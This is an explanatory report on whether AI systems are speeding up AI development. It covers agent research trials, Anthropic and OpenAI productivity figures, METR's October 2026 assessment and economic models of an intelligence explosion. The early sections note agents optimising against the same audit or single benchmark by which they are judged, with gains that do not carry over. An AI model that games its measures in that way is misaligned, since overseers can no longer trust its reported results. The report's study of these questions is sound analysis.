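For comparison, 28 researchers with an average of two and a half years in AI safety contributed 30 ideas, covering seven of the ten failures. They had up to eight hours to develop an idea, which the team then implemented and tested. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on each of the seven failures, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching.

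The team acknowledges that the two sides worked under very different conditions. The researchers never saw a result and couldn't revise their ideas, while the agents' figure is the best of about 150 scored methods per failure. On three of the seven failures, no human idea both passed the general ability check and scored above zero. Few training recipes work on the first attempt, so the comparison mostly shows the value of being able to try again and doesn't show that the agents had better judgment.

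A second comparison isolates judgment better. The team started each of 30 runs from one of the human ideas and let the agents choose their own direction in another 30. The two groups did about equally well, so a researcher's starting idea added little on these problems. However, the agents could rely heavily on published work. On the sycophancy problem, 98% of their methods built on the same known approach.

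The team also tested whether a model could post-train a slightly more capable one. Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an early version of Opus 4.8, tested more than 50 solutions in about 60 hours, and raised that version's score on an automated audit of the ten behaviours to 65%. The released Opus 4.8 scored 72% after Anthropic's full alignment training. Sonnet 5 therefore did part of the work of producing a stronger model, but it had optimised against that same audit, which covers only ten behaviours. People had also chosen both the audit and the limits on side effects.

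### Choosing the next step

Anthropic has also tried to measure research judgment directly, using 129 moments from its own researchers' Claude Code sessions between January and March 2026. In each case the researcher was investigating an open-ended problem, such as why a training run kept crashing, and took a detour before getting back on track. Anthropic showed various Claude models the work up to that moment and asked them to propose a next step. A separate Claude, which could see how the session turned out, then judged whether the model's proposal or the researcher's choice was better.

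Opus 4.5, the best model of November 2025, won 51% of these comparisons, and Claude Mythos Preview won 64% in April 2026. Every model faced the same moments, so the rise suggests that newer models make better decisions. But Anthropic selected moments at which the researcher had chosen badly, so almost any other proposal would have had a fair chance of winning. The 64% therefore doesn't show that the model has better judgment than the researchers.

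Anthropic repeated the test with 127 moments at which the researcher's next move was already strong, and the models' proposals won only about 20% of the time. If all decisions were of one of these two kinds, and a share q of them were detours, the model would win

0.64q + 0.20(1 − q)

of the comparisons. That exceeds one half only if q is above about 0.68, so researchers would have to go wrong in more than two-thirds of their decisions before the model was the better guide overall. A model could still be useful as a second opinion, if the researcher can tell when to take its advice.

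### Does success depend on a measurable target?

Agents did well in the trials where people gave them a number to raise and badly in the shadow evaluations, where nobody did. A number alone isn't enough, though, because the agents in the shadow evaluations had review scores for their drafts. They had to write a whole paper to get a score, and the scores hardly changed. By contrast, an agent working on sycophancy trained a model in half an hour and then learned which benchmarks had improved.

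The TabPFN question also had a natural measure, the AUROC of the alarm. But the usefulness of that measure depends on the examples of harmful and harmless changes used to calculate it, and the agent relied mostly on artificial ones. Chen, Wen and Kirchner had selected and checked several benchmarks for each failure before their agents started. When they let agents optimise against only one benchmark, the improvement didn't carry over to other tests. So, as in the scored tests, much of the judgment goes into choosing the measure before the agents begin.

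Anthropic acknowledges that weak-to-strong supervision was "unusually well-suited to automation" because it has a single objective score. The company suggests that running many cheap experiments might make up for a lack of research taste, and that designing good evaluations would then become the main bottleneck. In its account of AI building itself, Anthropic argues that breakthroughs in AI are years apart and that most progress between them comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it.

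If that is right, agents could do much of AI research even if they couldn't handle a question like the one about TabPFN. Kirgis and colleagues say they don't know how much of frontier AI development depends on open-ended research and how much consists of improving results on well-defined measures. The disagreement depends largely on that proportion, which none of these trials measured.

Bad research may look convincing when there is no good way to measure success on a question. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* that automated work on such questions could contain systematic errors that neither people nor agents notice. In the shadow evaluations, the reviewers could spot unsupported conclusions because they had spent months on the same questions. A company that gives agents a new question usually won't have a reviewer who has already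 answered it.

### Learning to predict experiments

Even with a clear measure such as the loss, each measurement can be expensive, so Lin and colleagues trained Qwen3.8-27B mostly on predicted results. Their method, LM2LM, gets these predictions from GPT-6 Sol, which they call a research world model. GPT-6 Sol's weights stay frozen, and its prompt contains records of real experiments, initially 100. Given a proposal, it predicts how much the change would lower the loss.

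Qwen writes eight proposals for the same situation, and each gets a reward r based on its predicted gain. Reinforcement learning then makes proposal i more or less likely according to its advantage:

A_i = r_i − (r_1 + r_2 + … + r_8) / 8

A proposal with an above-average reward becomes more likely, so the predictions only need to put the eight proposals in roughly the right order. The reward also includes a small bonus for less common kinds of change, and a proposal that repeats an earlier experiment ranks below every valid new one.

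Three times during training, the team ran some of the proposals and added the real results to the prompt. The average gain was 0.017 bits per byte when the team ran the proposals that GPT-6 Sol rated highest, compared with 0.011 when it ran the same number chosen at random. Errors in the highest ratings do the most damage because Qwen is about to learn from those ratings. In the variant that never got new results, a harmful optimiser change came to make up most of the proposals for one family of models. In the main run, the change's share of the proposals fell to 8% after the first update included its real effect.

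To check whether Qwen had learned anything general, the team retrained it without any experiments on the Qwen3 family of models, then tested it on that family. The retrained Qwen's proposals lowered the loss by an average of 0.054 bits per byte, compared with 0.022 for GPT-6 Sol with experimental records in its prompt and 0.004 for the untrained Qwen. The retrained Qwen's gain is more than ten times the typical difference between repeated runs.

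The test was small, however, covering 12 situations from two tasks, with models of 153 and 267 million parameters. The trained Qwen beat GPT-6 Sol in only 62.5% of comparisons, so a few large gains account for much of its lead. Two of the families it had trained on also used the same training text and evaluation as Qwen3, so the new family was more familiar than it might seem.

Results were also uneven in the main experiment, where Qwen trained on all the families but was tested on new model sizes and training budgets. The table shows the average reduction in loss, in bits per byte. Negative numbers mean the loss went up.

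| Model family | Situations tested | Untrained Qwen | GPT-6 Sol with records | Trained Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-3 | 29 | −0.0107 | −0.0012 | 0.0074 |
| Qwen3 | 12 | 0.0035 | 0.0298 | 0.0676 |
| NanoChat | 17 | −0.0113 | 0.0007 | −0.0019 |
| Marin | 2 | −0.0081 | 0.0166 | 0.0152 |

Qwen3 accounts for a fifth of the situations but nearly four-fifths of the trained model's total gain. Training made Qwen's proposals for NanoChat, Karpathy's small-model project, much less harmful, but they still raised the loss on average. The NanoChat recipe may have had little room for improvement, since GPT-6 Sol hardly improved it either.

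Lin and colleagues' results are good evidence that a model can learn to make better guesses about experiments and apply some of that skill to models it hasn't seen. This skill is narrower than research judgment. People had defined which settings a proposal could change, and the data, model size and evaluation stayed fixed. The team scored each proposal separately, so Qwen never had to run a long project or decide when to abandon one.

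## Records from inside AI companies

The agents in those trials worked on test problems that researchers had designed. The companies that build the most advanced models also keep records of their ordinary work, which are more direct evidence of whether AI already speeds up AI development.

AI companies publish figures on different stages of AI development, and a large gain at one stage can lead to a smaller gain at the next. The figures may cover how much code a company's models write, how many tasks its agents take over, how much faster its employees think they work, or how much its finished models improve.

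### Lines of code

In May 2026, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged into its codebase, up from a few percent before Claude Code came out in February 2025. Google has put its own figure at 75%.

Output per person is more informative than these shares, which would be just as high if engineers had stopped typing code and total output hadn't changed. Anthropic reports that its output per person stayed flat from 2021 to 2024, began to rise in 2025 and rose faster in 2026. In the second quarter of 2026, its typical engineer merged eight times as many lines of code a day as in 2024.

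Anthropic says the eightfold increase almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it measures the quantity of code and not its quality. A model may write 200 lines where a careful programmer would write 50, and some of the best edits to a training script change only one line. Some of the new code also does work that nobody would otherwise have done. In April 2026, for example, Claude made more than 800 fixes that made one class of errors a thousand times rarer in Anthropic's API, the interface that customers' programs use. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years. Anthropic probably wouldn't have assigned someone to the job for that long, so the fixes probably didn't save four years of labour. They also made the API more reliable, which doesn't make the next model more capable.

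Even so, an eightfold increase is hard to dismiss. In METR's *Notes*, a collection of informal research updates, Thomas Kwa argues that under standard economic assumptions it implies that coding agents alone more than double what an Anthropic researcher gets done. A simple model shows how such an inference can work. Suppose a researcher's output is

Y = C^s × X^(1−s)

where C is the amount of code, X is everything else the researcher does, and s is the share of working time that goes into code. If C rises eightfold and X stays the same, Y rises by a factor of 8^s. That is 2 if code takes a third of the time and about 2.8 if it takes half. But if half of the new code is padding, C has really risen only fourfold, and with s at a third the gain falls to about 1.6.

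In March 2026, METR found that open-source maintainers would reject about half of the changes by recent AI agents that had passed the tests in SWE-bench Verified. Anthropic's figure is less affected by this problem because it counts only code that the company accepted. Many of its staff think Claude's code was worse than human code in late 2025 and about as good by mid-2026, though not all agree. Claude also reviews proposed changes. Anthropic ran this review on past changes and found that it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind earlier failures of claude.ai.

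### Tasks that agents take over

A count of lines also doesn't show who worked out what the code should do. An engineer may have specified every function or given the agent only a description of the problem. In one case, a routine upgrade began to crash tens of thousands of training jobs at Anthropic. An engineer gave Claude access to the cluster and a few lines of explanation. Claude tested one setting at a time, found that an obscure debugging option was causing the crashes, and confirmed a fix. This took about two hours, compared with the two or three days Anthropic would normally expect.

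Anthropic reports that Claude succeeded in 76% of its most open-ended coding sessions in May 2026, 50 percentage points more than six months earlier. Another copy of Claude judges each session and counts it as a success if the agent clearly did what the user wanted without needing corrections. The success rate therefore depends on how well Claude recognises a good result, which is hard to judge in open-ended work.

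In September 2026, Anthropic published a broader measure, the R&D Automation Index. By this measure, Claude "led" less than 1% of the company's AI research and development in February and 26% in August, with people still supervising. Anthropic's own models made these ratings too. If the ratings are too generous by a constant amount, the level is wrong but most of the rise is real. A small bias would also be unlikely to explain such a large rise.

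The 26% is also hard to convert into speed. If Claude did that share of the work instantly and gave no help with the rest, the work as a whole would go 1/(1 − 0.26), or about 1.35, times as fast. The real gain could be larger, because Claude does help with the rest, or smaller, if the tasks Claude leads rarely delay a new model.

OpenAI made a similar claim in September 2026, when it announced that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher several days. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026), a person still had to intervene in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that the agents completed successfully. The agents might therefore have failed many of these tasks without supervision.

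OpenAI's research organisation now logs 3.1 agent-workdays for every eight hours of human labour, whereas in June the agents' total effort was still below that of the people. By mid-August, the median researcher who used coding agents was using more than $600 worth of model time a day at OpenAI's public prices, and those at the 90th percentile more than $7,000. These figures measure inputs to research, so four agents that pursue the same bad idea for a day add four agent-workdays even if they produce nothing.

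OpenAI sorted its agents' work into six phases of research, from choosing a direction to communicating the findings. It found that agents had become more active across these phases since January but still rarely did high-level planning. This fits the shadow evaluations, where agents handled the engineering well but chose their next steps badly. OpenAI also found that the number of experiments per active experimenter reached a record in August. Experiment counts are a better measure of progress than lines of code, but the company also had more compute available at the time, so the record doesn't show how much the agents contributed.

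OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), an update from 18 November, groups the company's measures into inputs, process and outputs. The outputs are lines of code changed, research experiments and OpenAI's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, the single score for general ability described earlier. Of these, only the index measures whether the finished models are better.

### How much faster people think they are

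Companies also ask their staff how much AI helps them. In March 2026, Anthropic polled 130 employees from its research teams. The median respondent estimated producing about four times as much with Claude Mythos Preview as without any AI. Anthropic considered this plausible but expected the true figure to be somewhat lower. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that by October, users of Anthropic's most capable internal model put their productivity at around 12 times what it would be without AI, double what staff had reported with Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier.

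Estimates from outside the company are much lower. METR's *Featured Research* page summarises a survey of 349 technical workers, whose median answer was that AI had made their work 1.4 to 2 times as valuable. METR doubts even that figure, partly because of the results of an experiment it ran the year before.

In that experiment, run in early 2025, 16 experienced developers worked on 246 tasks in open-source projects they knew well. They could use AI on a randomly chosen subset of the tasks. Those tasks took them 19% longer, yet afterwards they believed AI had cut their time by about 20%.

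The tools in that trial are long out of date, so the 19% is weak evidence of how AI affects programmers today. The developers' own estimates are more relevant. The developers had just done the work and knew their projects, but they still got the direction of the effect wrong. Staff at an AI company who answer a quick poll about a new model have less to go on, and they may also want the model to be good.

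METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) includes data from a follow-up trial with newer tools. Developers who had taken part in the first trial now finished tasks about 18% faster with AI, and newly recruited ones about 4% faster, but neither estimate was precise enough to rule out no effect. The bigger problem was that 30% to 50% of the developers said they had withheld some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. AI probably helped most on those tasks, so the trial likely understated its benefit. METR thought developers were probably faster with AI by early 2026 but could no longer measure by how much. As agents improve, the results of such trials will matter more, but fewer people will agree to work without AI, which will make the trials harder to run.

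Even an accurate figure for individuals wouldn't give the uplift of the company. Suppose AI makes half of the work behind a new model 12 times faster and has no effect on the other half, which might be waiting for training runs to finish. By Amdahl's law the whole then goes

1 / (0.5 + 0.5/12) ≈ 1.85

times as fast. A twelvefold gain at the keyboard and a company that progresses less than twice as fast are therefore compatible.

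### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

The best evidence on Anthropic as a whole comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). From 12 August to 29 October, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff examined how quickly Anthropic's models were improving and why. METR accepted no payment but had free use of Anthropic's models.

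Anthropic gave METR unusually broad access to internal information. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes METR's list of what it received. The list includes benchmark scores for unreleased models, the history of efficiency gains in pretraining and reinforcement learning, figures for training compute and headcount, spending on agents, internal surveys, and documents on research that AI had done autonomously. METR also interviewed about 15 staff. In a few cases, Anthropic withheld relevant information that it considered too sensitive to share.

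METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as from March 2024 to October 2025, but would not be surprised if the true multiple were closer to 1.3 or 3. Most METR staff on the project hold this view, though they still disagree among themselves. They had thought a clear acceleration unlikely because improvements tend to get harder to find and progress has relied heavily on growing compute.

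### Where the factor of 1.9 comes from

The central measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. In simple terms, METR compared the slope of the index over time before and after October 2025:

r = (points gained per year after October 2025) / (points gained per year before)

METR's main estimate of r is 1.9, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. For example, r would be 1.9 if the index had been rising by 10 points a year and then rose by 19. The estimate implies that Anthropic made about as much progress in one year as it previously made in two.

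The result depends on several choices. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes them along with the main estimate. The table also includes the figure from the system card for Claude Haiku 5.5, which Anthropic released shortly before METR published its assessment.

| Estimate | Acceleration |
|---|---|
| METR's main estimate | 1.9 (95% interval 1.5–2.8) |
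| Anthropic's estimate in the Haiku 5.5 system card | 1.7 |
| METR's estimate with models from all developers included | 1.4 |
| Range across METR's other choices of analysis | 1.1–2.9 |

METR's main figure is higher than the system card's because METR also included new, unreleased Anthropic models. Three of these, which Anthropic called Models 2, 3 and 4, finished training between July and October 2026. Mowshowitz points out that someone who looked only at public models could see a single jump with Claude Mythos and an otherwise unchanged rate, but that the internal models make this reading untenable. They add strong evidence, but it rests on few data points. The last points in a series strongly affect the slope of a line fitted to it, and here the public can't test the models behind them.

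The estimate that includes all developers is only 1.4, which is harder to interpret. METR offers two explanations. Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, which would exaggerate the later rise and favour the lower estimate. Or other companies may tune their models to benchmarks more than Anthropic does, which would distort the comparison and favour the higher estimate.

A mistake about the earlier period can matter as much as one about the present. In the example above, if the index had risen by 13.6 points a year before October 2025 instead of 10, the later 19 points would be an acceleration by a factor of only 1.4. METR says it may have overestimated the acceleration, partly because Anthropic's growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually low.

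The index also covers tasks whose answers are easy to check. Todd's best guess in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* is that Anthropic's index has more coding and agent tasks than Epoch's, which depends more on progress in mathematics at its upper end. A company would most want coding and agent abilities for automating its research, but it can also easily produce automatically scored training tasks for them. Models could improve twice as fast on such tasks without improving twice as fast at choosing a research question. For this reason, METR restricts its conclusion to well-specified tasks and is less certain about broader ones. But it also notes that growth in the index has sometimes understated growth in the models' real-world effects.

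### Is AI the cause?

A faster rise in the index could come from more chips, better researchers or a lucky discovery. METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. On the main estimate, Anthropic is progressing at 1.9 times its old rate. AI would account for 0.72 of the 0.9 increase, so without the additional help from AI the company would be progressing at about 1.2 times its old rate. The 80% covers only AI's part in the increase. The old rate already included some help from AI, since Claude Code came out in February 2025.

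The public part of the argument mostly rules out other explanations. METR is confident that the growth of training compute didn't speed up, which excludes the most obvious one, but Anthropic's use of agents had grown enormously. In interviews, staff described large gains from AI, and METR considers the interviews and surveys consistent with a doubling in the pace of progress.

None of this evidence comes close to a controlled experiment. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR called the informal polls with the twelvefold gain very weak evidence, because staff had put little effort into their answers and an individual's gain isn't the same as the company's. The argument by elimination works only if the list of other causes is complete. A few good ideas about data or reinforcement learning could raise the index quickly for a year, and staff who had used Claude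 to test those ideas might sincerely credit Claude with much of the result.

The timing raises a further doubt about attributing the acceleration to AI. METR thinks other causes probably played a large part in the acceleration of late 2025 and that AI's share has grown since. This is plausible because the agents improved a lot over those months. But then AI's contribution had to grow as the other causes faded to keep the index rising as fast, and one year of scores can hardly show such a change. The attribution to AI would look much weaker if the early growth rate turned out to be unusual, or if the research teams that used agents most turned out to have made no faster progress than the others. It would look stronger if progress kept accelerating as agents took over more of the work, with no matching change in compute or staff.

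### Assistance and autonomy

The acceleration METR describes comes mainly from people working with AI. Anthropic staff told METR that fully autonomous work had contributed much less, although there were signs that it would soon matter more. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces a post in which Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, summarised METR as concluding that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own.

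That distinction matters for the claim that improvements can recurse. At Anthropic, better models already seem to help people produce the next models sooner, which is recursive self-improvement in the broader sense. But people still take part in every round. In mid-2026, an employee quoted by Anthropic said that "humans have ideas" and the models implement and test them about ten times faster than before. Claude's 52-fold speed-up of a training program is an example of the work people hand over, as the earlier tests would suggest.

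METR also looked for limits that might soon stop the acceleration, and saw no sign that algorithms, training compute, compute for experiments or data would seriously hold Anthropic back in the next 12 months. It isn't confident in this finding, because its understanding of several of the limits changed more than once as Anthropic provided more detail. Anthropic expects human review to become a bottleneck if Claude can write code faster than people can check it. METR published no measurement of how far the acceleration could go, which would be stronger evidence than not finding a limit.

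### The evidence that METR couldn't publish

METR sent Anthropic a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic had the right to remove anything that wasn't already public. Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, including its analysis of possible bottlenecks. METR could still publish its main conclusions and say where they relied on the removed evidence.

The index and the interviews are therefore only the part of the case that Anthropic allowed METR to describe. Mowshowitz thinks METR is implying that the full case is stronger. It may be, but METR also writes that much of the undisclosed evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were unsure how to put it together. METR acknowledges that the public has to rely on its judgment far more than would be ideal.

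McCandlish defended the redactions. He accepted that they make METR's work harder to check but said that publishing what drives the speed-up could show other companies how to go faster. That concern is reasonable because a detailed account of which changes worked would help any competitor. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in keeping those details private. It was preparing to sell shares to the public at the time, and rapid progress can attract investors, even when the chief executive is calling for the industry to slow down.

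The two Anthropic employees who worked most closely with METR met with it often, collected data and did some of the analysis. METR believes they know more about measuring this acceleration than anyone else at the company. Their involvement probably made the assessment better informed, but it also gave Anthropic more influence over how METR understood the data than it would have had in a fully independent audit.

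Giving outside evaluators access inside a company may reduce some of these problems. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that in October Anthropic gave six METR employees office space, company computers and access to internal tools similar to what its own risk teams have. They can publish their assessments without approval, and Anthropic can remove only certain kinds of information, such as customer data and some details of how its models are built.

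### Anthropic's own estimates

Before METR's assessment, the public had mainly Anthropic's own account. The company's first Risk Report, from February 2026, covered the danger that AI might automate or greatly accelerate AI research, among other risks. METR (2026) reviewed that part in May and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of its staff, which METR considered weak evidence because of its small sample, coarse questions and framing. METR also thought the argument overlooked the possibility that AI could substantially speed up research well before it could do all of it.

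The second Risk Report came out on 14 August and covered the models Anthropic had up to 15 July. In it, Anthropic stated that AI was making the company's research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version, which METR could read, was less definite. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version's central estimate was just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the overall speed-up exceeded 2. METR calculated from figures in the private report that one of the main indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97.

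KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* quotes METR's conclusion that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring". The report's wording about a factor of 2 was technically consistent with the company's best estimate of 1.97, but a reader was unlikely to guess that the estimate was so close to 2.

The two organisations also made different comparisons. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) describes the August figure as a comparison with how fast the work would go without AI. METR got 1.9 by comparing the recent rise in the index with the rise in an earlier period, when Anthropic already used some AI. Either number could be above 2 while the other was below it. In September, the system card for Claude Opus 5.5 estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5, and Anthropic still didn't report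 a sustained doubling. The later figures of 1.7 and 1.9 don't mean that the company sped up that much within weeks, because 1.5 was a minimum and METR's calculation added new models.

The exact number matters because Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for AI that dramatically accelerates research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with the company that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. After reading the assessment and Anthropic's policy, Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, went further and wrote that the company appeared to have crossed the threshold for "dramatic acceleration".

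The evidence can't show whether Anthropic is just above or just below a doubling. METR's interval runs from 1.5 to 2.8, so the difference between 1.97 and 2 has no practical meaning. Recent models pass nearly all of Anthropic's scored tasks, so those can't be used to tell either. McCandlish wrote on 5 November that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. He promised that Anthropic would publish, in the coming weeks, its own analysis of its progress, including where it stands against its safety policy.

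### OpenAI's "High" rating

OpenAI rates its models for "AI self-improvement" under its Preparedness Framework, the policy it uses to decide what safeguards a model needs. In July 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) put all three GPT-5.6 models below the level it calls "High". OpenAI rates GPT-6.2 Astra, which it launched on 17 November, as High, but not the related GPT-6.2 Sol. It calls Astra the first such model it has deployed externally, in a system card that Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026) quotes at length. That wording leaves open whether a model inside the company reached High earlier.

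In the framework's April 2025 version, a model is rated High if its effect, compared with how OpenAI researchers worked in 2024, equals giving each of them a very capable mid-career research engineer as an assistant. A model can meet this threshold by helping with research while people choose every project. This definition also fits OpenAI's description of its automated intern.

The level above, "Critical", is much closer to the strict meaning of recursive self-improvement. A model would reach it by fully automating AI research. One sign would be that OpenAI could, for several months, make generation-sized improvements to its models in a fifth of the time they took in 2024, or about four weeks each. METR's central estimate for Anthropic is a speedup of about two times, though it uses a later baseline and a different measure.

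## What a self-sustaining loop would require: the economic models

METR found that Anthropic now improves its models about twice as fast as before. The company could stay at that rate, keep getting faster because each better model shortens the wait for the next one, or slow down again once its staff and agents have found the easier improvements. Economists have long studied which of these outcomes to expect in other industries, where inventions also help people make further inventions, and some now apply their economic models to AI research.

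Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, ask when AI would show self-sustaining acceleration, in which better AI speeds up progress without any growth in staff, chips or other outside inputs. They reserve "intelligence explosion" for capabilities that go to infinity in a finite time. In their models, progress can slow down even when AI does all the research, whereas I. J. Good thought that a machine able to design better machines would certainly set off an explosion.

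### The work that AI leaves over

Amdahl's law is the simplest of the models. If AI does a share p of the work s times faster and doesn't help with the rest, then

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Suppose a project takes 100 hours and AI does 80% of the work 10 times faster. Those 80 hours shrink to 8 and the other 20 don't change, so the project takes 28 hours and goes about 3.6 times faster. Even if the AI did its part instantly, the other 20 hours would remain, so the project could never go more than 5 times faster.

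Making the AI faster therefore helps little. If it does the same tasks 100 times faster instead of 10, the overall speed-up rises only from 3.6 to 4.8. Giving the AI more of the work helps more, because the ceiling on the speed-up rises as people's share of the work shrinks. If the AI stays 10 times faster but takes over three-quarters of the work people still do, the overall speed-up rises to 6.9. If it takes over all of it, the speed-up rises to 10.

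*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) presents a model in which better technology gets more AI research out of each chip and also shrinks the share of tasks that only people can do. If that share falls by 0.5% for each 1% improvement in the technology, a fourfold improvement would cut it from 20% to 10%. By Amdahl's law, the maximum speedup would then rise from 5 times to 10 times. On its own, more research per chip can't raise that limit, because extra work on one task doesn't make up for a lack of work on another.

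The human share of the work at Anthropic seems to be shrinking, if the company's ratings of how much work Claude leads are roughly right. But agents are still weakest at choosing what to try and when to give up. If people keep making those decisions, that could limit the pace of progress, even if the decisions take up little time today.

### Ideas that get harder to find

Even if AI took over everything, progress could slow because researchers tend to find the easy improvements first. The standard model of this comes from the economist Charles Jones, who published it in 1995. Applied to AI, it describes software efficiency, A, which doubles when a company needs half as much compute to train a model to the same ability. A grows at the rate

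g = c × E^λ × A^(−β)

where E is research effort and c is a constant. The exponent λ measures how well extra effort adds up. At λ = 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. At 0.6 they are only about 1.5 times as fast, because some of them duplicate each other's work. The exponent β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. At β = 0.5, a team of fixed size progresses about 29% more slowly after each doubling of A.

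Now suppose AIs do all the research on a fixed number of chips, and better software lets proportionally more of them run there. E then rises in step with A, and

g ∝ A^λ × A^(−β) = A^(λ − β)

Growth accelerates only if λ/β exceeds 1. With λ = 0.6 and β = 0.5, each doubling of A multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.1, an increase of about 7%. If β is 0.7 instead, the factor is 2^(−0.1), a decrease of about 7%.

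A loop above the threshold could look like steady exponential growth for years. If the first doubling takes a year, the accelerating loop completes just under six doublings in five years, compared with five under steady growth. Mathematically, it would complete infinitely many doublings in about 15 years, though no real software improves without limit.

*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) argues that runaway growth of this kind is harder to reach than recent economic models suggest. It also describes growth that is faster than exponential but never becomes infinite. For example, if successive doublings take a year, half a year, a third of a year and so on, progress keeps accelerating, but the total time, 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … years, has no upper limit, so growth is still finite at every date. Generation time, the time one trip around the loop takes, is also central to the paper.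 If training a new model takes at least a month, a company can complete at most 12 rounds a year, however good its ideas are.

### Estimating the return to research

Researchers can estimate the ratio λ/β more easily than either exponent. Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill explain it in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* as the "returns to R&D". If doubling the research input doubles software efficiency, the returns are 1, and if it quadruples efficiency, they are 2. When software improves at a steady rate, growing effort must exactly offset growing difficulty, so

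λ/β = (growth rate of A) / (growth rate of research effort)

Cunningham and colleagues assume that efficiency has tripled every year and that research effort has also roughly tripled. This gives ln 3 / ln 3 = 1, exactly on the border between acceleration and slowing down. They also list other estimates of the growth in efficiency. Keeping their figure for research effort, these imply very different returns:

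| What the estimate covers | Yearly growth in efficiency | Implied λ/β |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining of small models | 1.5× | 0.4 |
| Pretraining at the largest scale | 2.5× | 0.8 |
| Pretraining, the estimate they use | 3× | 1.0 |
| All of training | 3.5× | 1.1 |
| All of training, a newer estimate | 10× | 2.1 |

The figure for research effort is no more certain. Outsiders have estimates of companies' total staff, but not of how many are researchers. They also have almost no data on what companies spend running AI agents for research. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. If research effort is growing much faster than threefold a year, the true return is lower than in the table, unless efficiency is also growing faster.

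According to the blog post *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, which summarises the debate, Luis Garicano and Alex Imas estimated an economic model and concluded that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find. In Jones's formula, this means β is above zero. A positive β makes an explosion less likely but doesn't rule one out. If λ is 0.6, for example, the loop accelerates for any β below 0.6.

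### When chips are the limit

So far the calculation assumes that research needs only researchers. But AI researchers also need chips to run experiments, and if their number grows while the number of chips stays fixed, many of them may have no chips to use.

How much this matters depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily one input can replace another. If researchers become 1% more expensive relative to compute, a company that minimises its costs will use σ% more compute per researcher. Inputs with σ above 1 are substitutes, and inputs with σ below 1 are complements. With equal weights on compute K and labour L, research output is

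F = (0.5 K^r + 0.5 L^r)^(1/r), where r = (σ − 1)/σ

At σ = 0.5, r is −1 and the formula simplifies to 2KL/(K + L). If K and L both start at 1, output is 1. Ten times the labour raises it to 1.82, and unlimited labour only doubles it. The table shows how many times output rises when compute stays fixed:

| σ | 10× the labour | 100× the labour | Unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.08 | 1.08 | 1.08 |
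| 0.5 | 1.82 | 1.98 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 2.9 | 7.5 | 512 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 10 | no limit |
| 2 | 4.3 | 30 | no limit |

Compute and labour are complements in all of the first three rows, yet the ceiling ranges from almost nothing to 512 times the original output. Someone who expects a shortage of chips to stop an intelligence explosion early therefore has to show that σ is well below 1, not just that compute and labour are complements.

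Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, worked out when a loop that improves only software would keep accelerating. If σ is above 1, the condition is again that λ exceeds β. If σ is exactly 1, λ is first multiplied by labour's share of the weight, so with equal weights λ/2 must exceed β. The earlier example, with λ at 0.6 and β at 0.5, then no longer accelerates. If σ is below 1, β has to be negative, which means ideas would have to get easier to find as software improves. Whitfill and Wu consider this fairly implausible, because a constant number of human researchers could then cause an explosion without any AI. These conditions describe the long run. With σ at 0.9, software could still improve a great deal before the shortage of chips slowed it down.

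### Two answers from the same data

To estimate σ, Whitfill and Wu collected data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024, 27 company-years in all. They looked at how much more compute per employee the companies used as compute got cheaper relative to wages:

ln(research compute / staff) = constant + σ × ln(wage / price of compute)

The first version gave σ = 2.58, which would make compute and labour strong substitutes. The second version assumed that researchers need experiments close in size to the company's largest models, so the relevant input is research compute divided by the compute used to train those models. This gave σ = −0.10. The model doesn't allow negative values, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. At zero, extra researchers are useless without extra experiments.

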